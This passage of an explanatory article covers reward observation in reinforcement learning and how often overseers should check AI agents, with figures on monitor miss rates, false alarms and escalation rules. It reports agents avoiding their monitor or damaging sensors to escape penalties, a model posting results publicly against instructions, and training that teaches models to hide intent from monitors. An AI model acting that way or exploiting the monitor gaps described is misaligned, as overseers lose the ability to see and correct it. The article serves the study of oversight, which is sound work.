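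Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating the outcome. A language model predicts what the customer would buy and what would happen next, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving a rating. With this method, the true score rose during training and ended above zero, and satisfaction rose too. The retrained chatbot also did better than the conventionally trained one on separate tests of truthfulness, false claims and flattery. Liang and colleagues report that it improved both outcomes and satisfaction in a study with real people.

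They argue that the simulation helps even when it is inaccurate, as long as its errors do not depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot then gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations. It could still learn to recommend products whose faults the simulation regularly misses, since these would get good simulated outcomes whatever it said about them. This is unlikely in the shopping task, where the simulation only has to check whether a product has a listed feature. Predicting whether a code change will cause a failure three weeks later is much harder, and a simulation that fails to predict the failure would rate the change as highly as a reviewer who saw it only on the first day.

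## Does it matter how often an agent sees its reward?

If rewards go missing at random, an agent that sees one in four needs four times as many attempts to see the same number of rewards, but otherwise loses nothing. The frequency matters more if the feedback changes what the agent practises, or if the agent's own actions determine which rewards it sees.

### Feedback at different rates

In *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) trained agents to reach a target with simulated robot arms. The agent always saw its reward, which was 1 for reaching the target and 0 for any other move. A simulated teacher supplied a second signal. After each move, the teacher had a fixed probability of checking whether the hand had moved away from the target. If the teacher checked and it had, the agent undid the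 move and tried another.

The researchers compared 11 probabilities, from 0 to 99%, on two robots: NAO, a small humanoid, and KUKA, an industrial arm. They trained 20 agents for each setting and tested them without the teacher. The table shows the change in failure rate, in percentage points, compared with agents that never had a teacher. "Early" is when the fastest group reached a first milestone, and "best" is the lowest failure rate at any point in training. A dash means no statistically significant difference.

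| Robot and joints used | Early, 50% of moves checked | Early, 99% checked | Best, 50% checked | Best, 99% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, 2 joints | −21.4 | −19.9 | −4.0 | −4.2 |
| NAO, 4 joints | −33.8 | −49.8 | – | +3.2 |
| KUKA, 2 joints | – | +11.2 | −4.3 | −3.7 |
| KUKA, 4 joints | −23.3 | +11.4 | – | +2.1 |
| KUKA, 7 joints | −6.4 | +8.8 | −6.9 | −1.8 |

No single checking frequency was best. Almost constant checking by a teacher gave the four-joint NAO robot a large early lead but a slightly worse final result. On the seven-joint KUKA robot, it badly delayed learning. When the fastest KUKA agents were missing 10% of targets, agents checked 99% of the time had a failure rate 81 percentage points higher than agents with no teacher, although the checked agents eventually overtook them.

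Earlier studies disagreed about frequent feedback, and these results show how several of them could be right. According to Harnack and colleagues, Millán-Arias and colleagues found that too much feedback delayed the start of learning, although the agents caught up later. Stahlhut and colleagues found that more feedback improved performance and reduced the spread between agents trained from different random seeds. Harnack and colleagues saw a related kind of stability in three of the five tasks, where agents with little feedback reached a good level and then got worse, while agents with frequent feedback did not decline. But the researchers tuned the learning rate and other settings only on short runs of agents without a teacher, which may explain the late decline.

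The researchers suggest that frequent correction delays learning when it makes the task too easy. An agent that must undo nearly every bad move is rarely in a bad position, so it doesn't learn how to recover from one. To measure how much the teacher helped, they compared how often untrained agents failed with and without feedback. At the early feedback frequencies that worked best, the failure rate was 78% to 95% of the rate without feedback. For example, if an untrained arm misses 80% of targets alone, it should still miss 62% to 76% with the teacher's help. This range comes from the same five tasks, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

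The researchers also tried changing the feedback frequency during training. On the two-joint KUKA, they began with no feedback, then checked 50% of moves and finally 99%. With this schedule, the robot learned quickly at first, reached a good final result, and did better overall than with the fixed frequencies. However, the researchers had chosen the schedule after seeing how those frequencies performed on the same task.

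How much accurate feedback a language model needs depends partly on what the rest of its reward trains it to do. In the earlier experiment on decimal sums, runs that were collapsing needed accurate scores five times as often as runs that had plateaued.

### A reward of zero is not a missing reward

The robot arms had a sparse reward, which is usually zero but always visible. The agent could learn from a zero that its move had not reached the target. When a reward is unobserved, the agent cannot tell whether its action was excellent or disastrous.

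Sparse rewards slow learning because the agent rarely finds anything to reinforce. Unobserved rewards can cause problems even when informative rewards are plentiful. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor in which the agent sees a useful reward at every step, except when it picks up either of two coins. Not seeing those two rewards is enough to make the agent settle for the wrong coin.

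Missing rewards can also bias an average, even when every reward the agent sees is accurate, if the chance of seeing a reward depends on its size. Suppose an action earns 1 half the time and 0 half the time, and the agent sees every 0 but only half of the 1s. In 100 attempts, it sees about 50 zeros and 25 ones, which average 0.33 instead of the true 0.5. Counting the 25 missing rewards as zeros lowers the average further, to 0.25.

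### When the supervisor leaves the room

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, extended the usual model of reinforcement learning to cover missing rewards. Their model has two parts:

- the environment, in which the agent's actions change the situation and earn a true reward
- the monitor, which has its own states, actions and rewards, and determines what the agent sees of the true reward

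For a household robot, the monitor's state might be whether the owner is at home, and a monitor action might be calling the owner over. The monitor's reward is often negative because watching the robot takes time or money. At each step the agent sees the monitor's reward and a proxy reward, which depends on the true reward and on the monitor's state and action. The proxy reward is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved".

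The agent's goal is to maximise

sum over steps of γᵗ⁻¹ × (true reward + monitor reward)

where γ is the discount on later reward. The true reward counts whether or not the agent sees it.

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a human supervisor who rewards an agent and then leaves. The agent no longer sees rewards, but its task stays the same because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

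Suppose a robot earns +1 for washing a dish and −1 for breaking one, and it can call its supervisor to watch at a cost of 0.2. The robot could treat missing rewards in three ways:

| | Wash, supervisor called | Wash, alone | Break, supervisor called | Break, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.8 | 1 | −1.2 | −1 |
| Count missing rewards as zero | 0.8 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Skip the update | 0.8 | initial guess | −1.2 | initial guess |
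| Predict the reward from earlier readings | 0.8 | 1 | −1.2 | −1 |

A robot that counts missing rewards as zero learns to call the supervisor when it expects to do well and to work alone when it expects to break something. Parisi and colleagues warn against this kind of result, in which an agent avoids its monitor or damages a sensor to escape penalties. If the robot instead skips the update when a reward is missing, it never learns what its unsupervised actions are worth. Only the third method, which trains a reward model on the visible rewards and uses its predictions to fill in the missing ones, gets all four values right.

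*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) compared the three methods on a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a 10 × 10 room. The robot earned +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. At each step it could ask to see its reward, for a penalty of 0.2. The agent with a reward model soon stopped asking and earned the most. The agent that skipped updates kept asking whenever it watered a plant, and the one that counted missing rewards as zero asked at every step. The table above does not fully explain why that agent also asked while walking, since doing so incurs the penalty and reveals only a reward of zero.

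### Exploring in order to see rewards

A reward model learns from observed rewards, which common exploration methods may not collect. Many of these methods are optimistic, meaning the agent assumes untried actions are very good, tries them, and lowers its estimates when the rewards are worse than expected. This fails if the agent never sees those rewards, because it then has no evidence for lowering its estimates.

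In Parisi and colleagues' corridor, a small coin lies just to the left of the agent and a large coin lies far to the right. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts by assuming that both coins are equally valuable. It takes the nearer one without seeing the reward, so it has no reason to change its estimate and takes the same coin again. It doesn't push the button because, by its estimates, that would only add a penalty to a plan that is already ideal.

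Their method keeps exploration separate from estimates of reward. At each step, the agent finds the combination of situation and action that it has tried least often, and calculates

log(steps so far) / number of times it has tried that combination

If the result is above a threshold, the agent tries the combination. Otherwise it does whatever currently seems best. With a threshold of 1, the agent must have tried every combination about 10 times by step 10,000 and 14 times by step 1,000,000. It therefore never stops exploring, but it spends a shrinking share of its time doing so.

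The agent also learns how to reach each combination, using a separate set of estimates trained on an artificial reward of 1 for arriving. It can always see this reward because it knows where it is, so missing task rewards do not interfere with this learning. The agent then pushes the button simply because it has rarely done so.

The agent's behaviour provably converges to the best possible under three conditions: it can get from any situation to any other, it can see each reward in at least one state of the monitor, and the monitor never shows an incorrect reward. Because of the last condition, the proof does not cover the verifier errors that take up most of the earlier sections.

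The experiments tested the method on small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor. One hid non-zero rewards at random half the time, and the others penalised the agent for observing rewards, for example by requiring a correct sequence of penalised actions. Over 100 runs of each setting, only the new method found the best behaviour in a large majority of runs on every task. All the competing methods also used a reward model, so the model alone was not enough without suitable exploration. When the agent could see every reward and actions had predictable effects, simple optimism worked best.

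### Rewards that stay hidden

Some rewards may never be visible to the agent, for instance because the supervisor never works evenings or the sensors do not reach one of the rooms. The agent then cannot find out whether its behaviour is the best possible, however much it explores.

Kazemipour and colleagues therefore set a more modest goal. The agent assumes that any reward it can never see is the worst one possible, and does as well as it can on that assumption. In their example, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts, it stops going left and takes the gold, even if the treasure is on the left.

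Assuming the worst from the start would stop the agent from finding rewards that are merely hard to see. The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes for looking at rewards it has never seen. In these, the agent estimates how likely each attempt is to reveal the reward. After n attempts without success, the highest plausible chance is

1 − e^(−b/n)

where b sets the level of confidence. If b is 3, which corresponds to 95% confidence, the chance could still be 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The agent gradually loses interest in rewards that seem permanently hidden. In practice, the number of these episodes grows with the logarithm of the total, so they become rarer as training continues.

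Kazemipour and colleagues prove a limit on how many steps the agent can spend behaving noticeably worse than the goal. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If ρ falls from 100% to 5%, the limit becomes 20 times as large. They also show, in a simpler setting, that no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence on ρ. The formula is useful for comparing how often agents see rewards, but not for predicting training time, because it also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 10 billion at the discount factor γ used in their tests.

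In one test, the agent had to reach a treasure worth 1 while avoiding a snake worth −10 and several squares whose rewards it could never see. To see any other reward, it had to give up 0.2 of reward per step. With the new algorithm, the agent learned to avoid the squares with hidden rewards and reach the treasure, even when giving up reward revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time, though it then learned much more slowly. Giving the algorithm a correct description of the monitor in advance cut the number of steps by 30%. With the 2024 method, the agent kept walking onto the squares with hidden rewards because the method never corrected its random first guess about them. Across 48 test settings, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

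The hidden squares in that test were worth −10, the worst possible reward, so the pessimistic assumption happened to be right. If they had held treasure, the agent would have wrongly avoided them and never discovered its mistake.

### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

Both algorithms keep separate records for each situation, so seeing a reward in one room gives them no information about the next. The plant-watering task has more than 10¹⁸ possible situations, far too many to record separately. Mohammedalamen and Bowling instead used neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones.

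In one experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room, so it could not confirm whether plants on the right needed water. But the reward model predicted that they did, because they looked the same as the plants on the left, and the robot watered both sides about equally well.

The researchers then added four cacti to the right half, where the robot saw no rewards. The robot lost 1 point each time it watered a cactus. Its input encoded cacti differently from ordinary plants, but it watered both about equally often. The reward model had no training data on cacti and predicted the wrong reward for watering them, which the researchers call overgeneralisation. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) add a formal definition in the journal version of the paper, and state that the method assumes every reward the agent sees is accurate.

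The robot now saw rewards for both plants and cacti on the left, and met unfamiliar plants on the right. To make it more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. At each training step, they drew ten of these models and improved the robot's behaviour according to the average of the few that gave it the lowest reward. If the models' predictions differ for a new kind of plant, the lowest ones discourage watering it.

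With a single reward model, the robot watered one unfamiliar kind of object 4.0 times per episode, compared with 3.3 times for ordinary plants on the left. The object's encoding was the exact opposite of a cactus's, which the researchers think made it look like an especially good plant. Caution cut the figure to about 0.8 and increased the watering of ordinary plants by 16% to 30%. The rate without caution varied a lot between runs, and the 95% interval around 4.0 was 0.8 to 8.0.

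This approach depends on the models disagreeing. If all 500 make the same wrong guess about an unfamiliar plant, the most pessimistic one will be wrong too, as with the panels of judges that shared an error. Caution also doesn't prevent all the damage from wrong guesses, because a robot that never waters unfamiliar plants will kill those that need water.

### When is a reading worth its price?

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a medical trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. Whether to keep paying for evaluations depends on how much the trial could still gain from the extra information.

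Suppose the trial favours treatment A, which has a 60% chance of being the better treatment, and the better treatment is worth £100 more per patient. If 1,000 future patients will receive the chosen treatment, knowing for certain which is better is worth 40% × £100 × 1,000 = £40,000. That would pay for eight more evaluations, which are very unlikely to settle the question after 200 failed to, so the trial should stop. With 100,000 future patients, the answer is worth £4 million, enough for 800 evaluations, and continuing may make sense.

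Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a workshop in 2016, studied when agents should observe their reward if each reading carries a fixed penalty. When the options' average rewards don't change, the best plan is to take readings at first and then stop for good. An agent that skips a reading learns nothing, so at the next step it has the same information and less time to benefit from a new reading, which means a reading that wasn't worth the penalty before still isn't.

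Paying for readings also makes learning fundamentally more expensive. To tell apart two options whose average rewards differ by d, an agent needs roughly 1/d² readings. Without a price, each test of the worse option loses only d, so the total cost is about d × 1/d² = 1/d. With a price of c per reading, it is about c/d². Over n rounds, the agent could instead skip the comparison and risk losing n × d. The hardest cases are those where comparing and not comparing cost about the same:

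| | Hardest difference to detect | Loss over n rounds | Loss over 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free readings | d ≈ 1/√n | about √n | about 1,000 |
| Each reading costs 1 | d ≈ 1/n^(1/3) | about n^(2/3) | about 10,000 |

An agent should buy a reading when the expected benefit exceeds the price, but judging readings one at a time leads it to stop too early. After 20 readings of each option, one more seems worthless because it will rarely change which option looks better, although 30 more might well do so. Krueger and colleagues' rule of thumb compares the price of all the readings needed to change the agent's choice with the loss it expects from committing now. In their tests, this rule never quite beat the best alternative but performed more consistently across different prices.

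Some reward readings can't help an agent choose its actions, so they aren't worth even a small penalty. Every game of chess begins from the same position, for example, so knowing that position's reward can't help a player choose a move. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a corridor that forks at the end, where only the rewards beyond the fork affect the agent's choice. Algorithms that estimated the value of each reading separately did best there because they avoided the penalty for the other readings. In another corridor, with a reward only at the far end, the same algorithms took too many readings and did worse overall.

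Ordinary learning methods work badly when an agent incurs a penalty for seeing its reward. Schulze and Evans point out that taking an action and seeing the reward is always worth less than taking the same action without seeing it, by exactly the size of the penalty. A learner that compares these values correctly will therefore avoid looking, even if it still knows too little to act well. The robot in the earlier example, which counted missing rewards as zero, had the opposite fault and called its supervisor too often. Whether an agent avoids or seeks its monitor can thus depend on the value it assigns to rewards it does not see.

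Their own algorithm plans ahead by simulating what the agent might learn from a reading and how it would use that knowledge. An earlier version requested too few readings because the simulated agent mostly ignored what it had just learned. Once the simulated agent used that knowledge, the simulations reflected the value of readings. The improved algorithm was nearly optimal on small problems, but it needs so much simulation that it is hard to apply to large ones.

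Even an ideal agent eventually stops asking to see its reward if asking carries any penalty. This is sensible for its own learning while the task stays the same, but it means nobody is checking whether the task has changed. The monitor's reward can also be positive, so designers who want an agent to stay under observation can reward it for being observed. Asking is then worthwhile even when the agent has nothing left to learn.

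## How often should overseers check an agent?

An ideal agent eventually stops accepting a penalty to see its reward, so someone else has to keep looking for faults. Frequent checks find faults sooner, but they also produce more false alarms and more chances for overseers to react to random variation.

### Detection time and false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks an agent every T hours, and each check catches an existing fault with probability s. A fault can begin at any moment between two checks, so the first check comes T/2 hours later on average. If each check succeeds or fails independently, catching the fault takes 1/s checks on average, and the checks after the first add (1/s − 1) × T hours. Therefore

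mean time to detection = T/2 + (1/s − 1) × T = T × (1/s − 1/2)

If s is 0.5, this is 1.5 times the interval. The table also assumes that 1% of checks on a healthy agent raise a false alarm.

| Time between checks | Mean time to detection | False alarms a day, one agent | False alarms a day, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 0.24 | 240 |
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.4 | 1,440 |
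| 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 14 | 14,400 |

If 1% of checks raise a false alarm and each alarm takes a person five minutes to investigate, checking 1,000 agents every hour creates 20 hours of work a day. Checking them every minute creates 1,200 hours, enough for 150 people on eight-hour shifts. If one agent develops a real fault each day, the reviewers have to find it among 14,400 false alarms.

The team could require stronger evidence before each alarm. To bring the one-minute monitor down to 0.24 false alarms a day, its false alarm rate per check must fall from 1% to 0.017%. If the monitor's scores follow a normal distribution, the stricter threshold cuts s from 50% to about 10%, and the mean time to detection rises to about 9 minutes. That is still ten times faster than hourly checks with the same number of false alarms. However, the calculation assumes that every check provides as much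 new evidence as an hourly one, and a minute of activity usually provides less.

The best interval also depends on the harm. Let c be the cost of one check, including its share of false alarms, f the number of faults per hour and h the harm a fault does per hour until someone catches it. The total cost per hour is c/T + f × h × T × (1/s − 1/2), which is lowest at

T = √( c / (f × h × (1/s − 1/2)) )

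With a cost of 6 cents per check, one fault per 1,000 hours, harm of $100 an hour and s = 0.5, the best interval is 38 minutes. If the harm is 100 times as large, the best interval is only 10 times shorter, at 3.8 minutes.

This formula fails for harm that happens all at once. If an agent deletes a database, a check one minute later is too late, so overseers have to check before the agent acts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls (an agent's requests to run a command or use an outside service) were irreversible. If overseers can tell which calls are irreversible, they could check those in advance and the rest at intervals.

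### When successive checks make the same mistake

A monitor that misses a fault at 10:00 will often miss it at 10:01 for the same reason. Suppose a faulty agent switches to a different kind of work at random times, once an hour on average. After each switch, the monitor has a 0.5 probability of catching the fault, and its verdict stays the same until the next switch.

| Time between checks | Mean time to detection, independent errors | Mean time to detection, errors that last an hour |
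|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90 minutes | 125 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 61 minutes |

Checking 60 times as often now only halves the delay, and no interval can bring it below an hour. If half of all faults are undetectable to the monitor, s still averages 0.5, but checking more often will never catch those faults.

False alarms also repeat. If they too last an hour on average, the one-minute monitor still raises an average of 14 a day, but they come in runs of about 60, roughly one run every four days. A person who dismisses each run as a whole has far less work than the first table suggests.

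Adding a second monitor that uses different evidence can help overseers more than running the first one more often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that reads a coding agent's actions but not its reasoning. This check can catch a harmful action even if the reasoning looks innocent. If the actions look harmless but the intentions behind them are bad, a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch the problem.

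### Adding up evidence from several checks

An overseer can also combine evidence from several checks instead of deciding whether to raise an alarm after each one. Suppose a check flags a faulty agent 50% of the time and a healthy one 1% of the time. Each flag then multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each clean check multiplies them by 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.51. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, one flag raises the probability of a fault to about 5% and two raise it to about 71%. Two flags with the same innocent cause should count as one, because multiplying by 50 for each would overstate the probability of a fault.

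The statistician Abraham Wald turned this reasoning into the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. The overseer keeps multiplying until the result crosses an upper or a lower limit. If the overseer tolerates a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, the limits are 0.9/0.01 = 90 and 0.1/0.99 ≈ 0.10. In this example, two flags in a row end the test with an alarm, and four clean checks in a row end it with an all-clear.

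Wald's test suits a question whose answer doesn't change, such as whether a particular checkpoint exploits its tests. It is less suitable for an agent that works properly for a week and then goes wrong, because the overseer may have stopped looking, and a long clean record would outweigh the first flags if the overseer had simply kept adding. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

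new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score − 0.5)

Here a healthy agent's scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an alarm sounds when the total passes 5. A healthy agent's total tends to drift down by 0.5 per check and keeps returning to zero. If a fault raises the average score by 1, the total climbs by about 0.5 per check and reaches 5 after about ten checks.

The next table compares CUSUM with an alarm that uses one score at a time. Both give a false alarm about once in 930 checks when errors are independent.

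| Rise in average score caused by the fault | Checks needed, one score at a time | Checks needed, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 52 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 7 | 4 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.2 | 2 |

CUSUM detects small lasting changes much sooner than a threshold on a single score, but it needs a second reading to detect a blatant fault. Overseers can run both, with a very high threshold for the single score. CUSUM is no better than a filter at distinguishing a change in the agent from a change in the monitor.

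Anthropic uses a simpler rule of this kind in auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier reviews risky actions before they run. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to a person. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, so if its errors were independent, three wrong blocks in a row would almost never happen. But they may not be independent, because an agent that needs a harmless but suspicious-looking command may try it several times. The count toward the limit of 20 also never resets during a session, so at a 0.4% error rate, a harmless session would reach the limit after about 5,000 tool calls.

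### Looking repeatedly at a noisy comparison

A team that compares two agents faces a related problem. Suppose the team wants to know whether a new version fails more often than the old one, and in fact they fail equally often. The team tests the difference at regular intervals as results come in, and stops the first time it is significant at the 5% level.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false finding |
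|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |

Each look has a 5% chance of error, and the team acts on the most extreme one, so the chance of a false finding grows with the number of looks. With unlimited looks, a false finding is certain. The chance grows more slowly than it would with separate experiments, where ten would give a 40% chance, because successive looks share most of their data.

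The team can decide in advance how many looks it will take and set a stricter threshold for each. For five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 1.6% keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. The margins of error given earlier for audits also assume a single look, so a team that extends its audit until the result seems satisfactory can't rely on them.

### Why faster reports can weaken incentives

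The discussion so far has assumed that the agent does not change its behavior in response to checks. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, studied partners who work together repeatedly and do respond to monitoring. Each partner sees only noisy evidence of the other's effort. The paper compares three changes: (1) lowering the interest rate, which makes the future matter more; (2) shortening the period over which each choice stays fixed; and (3) shortening the delay before the partners receive accumulated information. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With noisy monitoring, lowering the interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes always make less cooperation possible when the rate is already low.

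A simplified example shows why the delay can help. A partner gains 1 point by skipping a day's work. A bad sign appears on 10% of days when the partner works and on 30% of days when the partner doesn't. If the partners punish each bad sign, skipping a day raises the chance of punishment by 20 percentage points, so a punishment of 5 points is enough to deter it. But a partner who always works is still punished on 10% of days, losing an average of 0.5 points a day.

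Now suppose the partners see the signs only at the end of each batch, and punish only if every sign in the batch was bad.

| Batch | Chance that an honest partner is punished | Punishment needed | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 5 | 0.50 |
| 2 days | 1% | 50 | 0.25 |
| 3 days | 0.1% | 500 | 0.17 |

In the three-day batch, skipping one day raises the chance of punishment from 0.1% to 0.3%, so the punishment must be 1/0.002 = 500 points. The loss from mistaken punishment is 0.5 points per batch instead of 0.5 per day. The partners must not see the signs early, because a good sign on the first day would rule out punishment and leave no reason to work on the other two. Losing the partnership can be a 500-point punishment only if its future is worth that much, which requires a low interest rate.

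Shorter periods between checks can do harm because each one provides less evidence. Suppose a diligent researcher makes one discovery a day on average and a lazy one makes one every two days. A week without a discovery is about 33 times as likely for the lazy researcher as for the diligent one. An hour without a discovery is only 1.02 times as likely, so an overseer who punished researchers for it would mostly be punishing bad luck.

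These results assume that both sides understand the punishments and care about the future, that they share the same noisy evidence, and that punishment destroys something of value. The last assumption fits AI agents fairly well, since suspending a useful agent on a false alarm wastes its work. The others fit less well. Training changes an agent through average rewards, so random errors can cancel out without any threat of punishment. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus, the model trained on hackable environments, showed no sign of pursuing reward beyond its current task, so a penalty in a later task might not deter it. An overseer also doesn't have to share what it sees. It can check every minute, stop a dangerous action at once and still release ordinary performance scores in batches. The theory therefore supports caution about how quickly an agent learns its results and about lasting penalties based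 on one noisy reading, but it gives little reason to check less often.

### People who get too many reports

Human overseers can also misuse frequent information. In *Is timely information always better?*, Lurie and Swaminathan (2009) studied decisions like a newsagent's choice of how many papers to order before knowing the day's demand. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data*, the participants were undergraduates, and they made worse decisions when reports came more often, particularly when the data were noisy. Lurie and Swaminathan found that frequent feedback made people focus too much on recent data and too little on comparisons across longer periods.

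An overseer of agents could easily make the same mistake. Suppose an agent completes 20 tasks an hour and fails 5% of them. By chance alone, about 7.5% of hourly reports, or nearly two a day, will show three or more failures, a failure rate of at least 15%. A daily report covers 480 tasks and would practically never show a rate that high. An overseer who changes the agent's instructions after each bad hour is responding to noise, and the next hour will usually look better whether or not the change helped.

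Strategic Finance's *When Less (Frequent) Is More* similarly reports that, in a field experiment with professionals who had a customer satisfaction target, detailed monthly feedback could lead to better performance than detailed weekly feedback. Neither study involved AI agents. In both, people had to make decisions from the reports, so a dashboard that collects data every minute but shows weekly averages might avoid the problem.

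### How people oversee coding agents

By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026 show that users moved away from this as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

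Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start, and they may give the agent harder tasks. The default settings also push new users towards approvals. An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that someone has caught a fault. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted these reasons, because the researchers could not read the sessions under privacy rules.

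Later data suggest that people may not read the requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users read. The post also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, working in a test environment, saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so s in the earlier formula fell as the number of checks grew.

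The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it let through. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, so human approval added even less to the classifier than the testers' low overall catch rate would suggest.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and people might read more carefully when they do. The post gives no false alarm rate for the experiment, which makes the 89% hard to judge. The earlier engineering post gives false alarm and miss rates for a previous version, measured on separate sets of real actions. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls. A slower second stage, which re-examined only the blocked calls, cut this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got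 through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate after the second stage could be from about 9% to 30%.

None of these studies assigned different checking frequencies at random, so they show how people supervise agents but can't establish how often they should.

### From single actions to whole sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which checking every action was not enough. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it also published them on GitHub. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed such behaviour, and the company paused access.

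OpenAI explains that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome the user would never have approved. Checking single steps more often would not solve this problem. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it grows and can pause the session. The user then decides whether the alarm was false.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious circumvention. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI gives no detection or false alarm rates, and replaying old incidents is a weak test of how well the monitor catches new kinds of failure. The model does not always repeat an action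 in a replay, so chance could explain some of the improvement. OpenAI might also be unaware of serious failures that the monitors missed after access resumed. It says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were evidently a practical burden.

A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a system that checks much more often. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The slower stages are necessary because, with so many checks, even a low error rate produces many false flags. In the software repair setup mentioned earlier, episodes averaged 131,000 tokens, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one token in 100,000 would raise more than one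 false flag per episode.

At that frequency, the interval between checks hardly affects the total delay. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A real fault could therefore continue for an hour after it is first detected, and faster investigation would shorten that time far more than extra checks would. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

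### Keeping a monitor out of training

Developers can respond to a monitor's alarm by pausing the agent or investigating. They can also feed the monitor's output into the reward, so that training discourages whatever raises alarms. The second use may reduce misbehaviour, but it also rewards misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of episodes and a monitor catches 80% of these cases, so it raises an alarm in 8% of episodes. After training against the monitor, the agent misbehaves in 5% of episodes, but mostly in forms the monitor misses, so the monitor catches only 10% of these cases.

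| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with misbehaviour | 10% | 5% |
| Episodes with an alarm | 8% | 0.5% |
| Episodes with undetected misbehaviour | 2% | 4.5% |

Misbehaviour has halved, but alarms have fallen to a sixteenth of their former rate, and undetected misbehaviour has more than doubled. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse an undetected case is than one that someone can stop. Overseers would also find the rise in undetected misbehaviour hard to notice, because the alarm rate they rely on looks excellent.

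Developers worry about this most for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's March 2025 recommendation against applying strong optimisation pressure to the reasoning of frontier models. OpenAI had found that this training could improve performance for a while, but it did not remove all misbehaviour and could make a model hide its intent.

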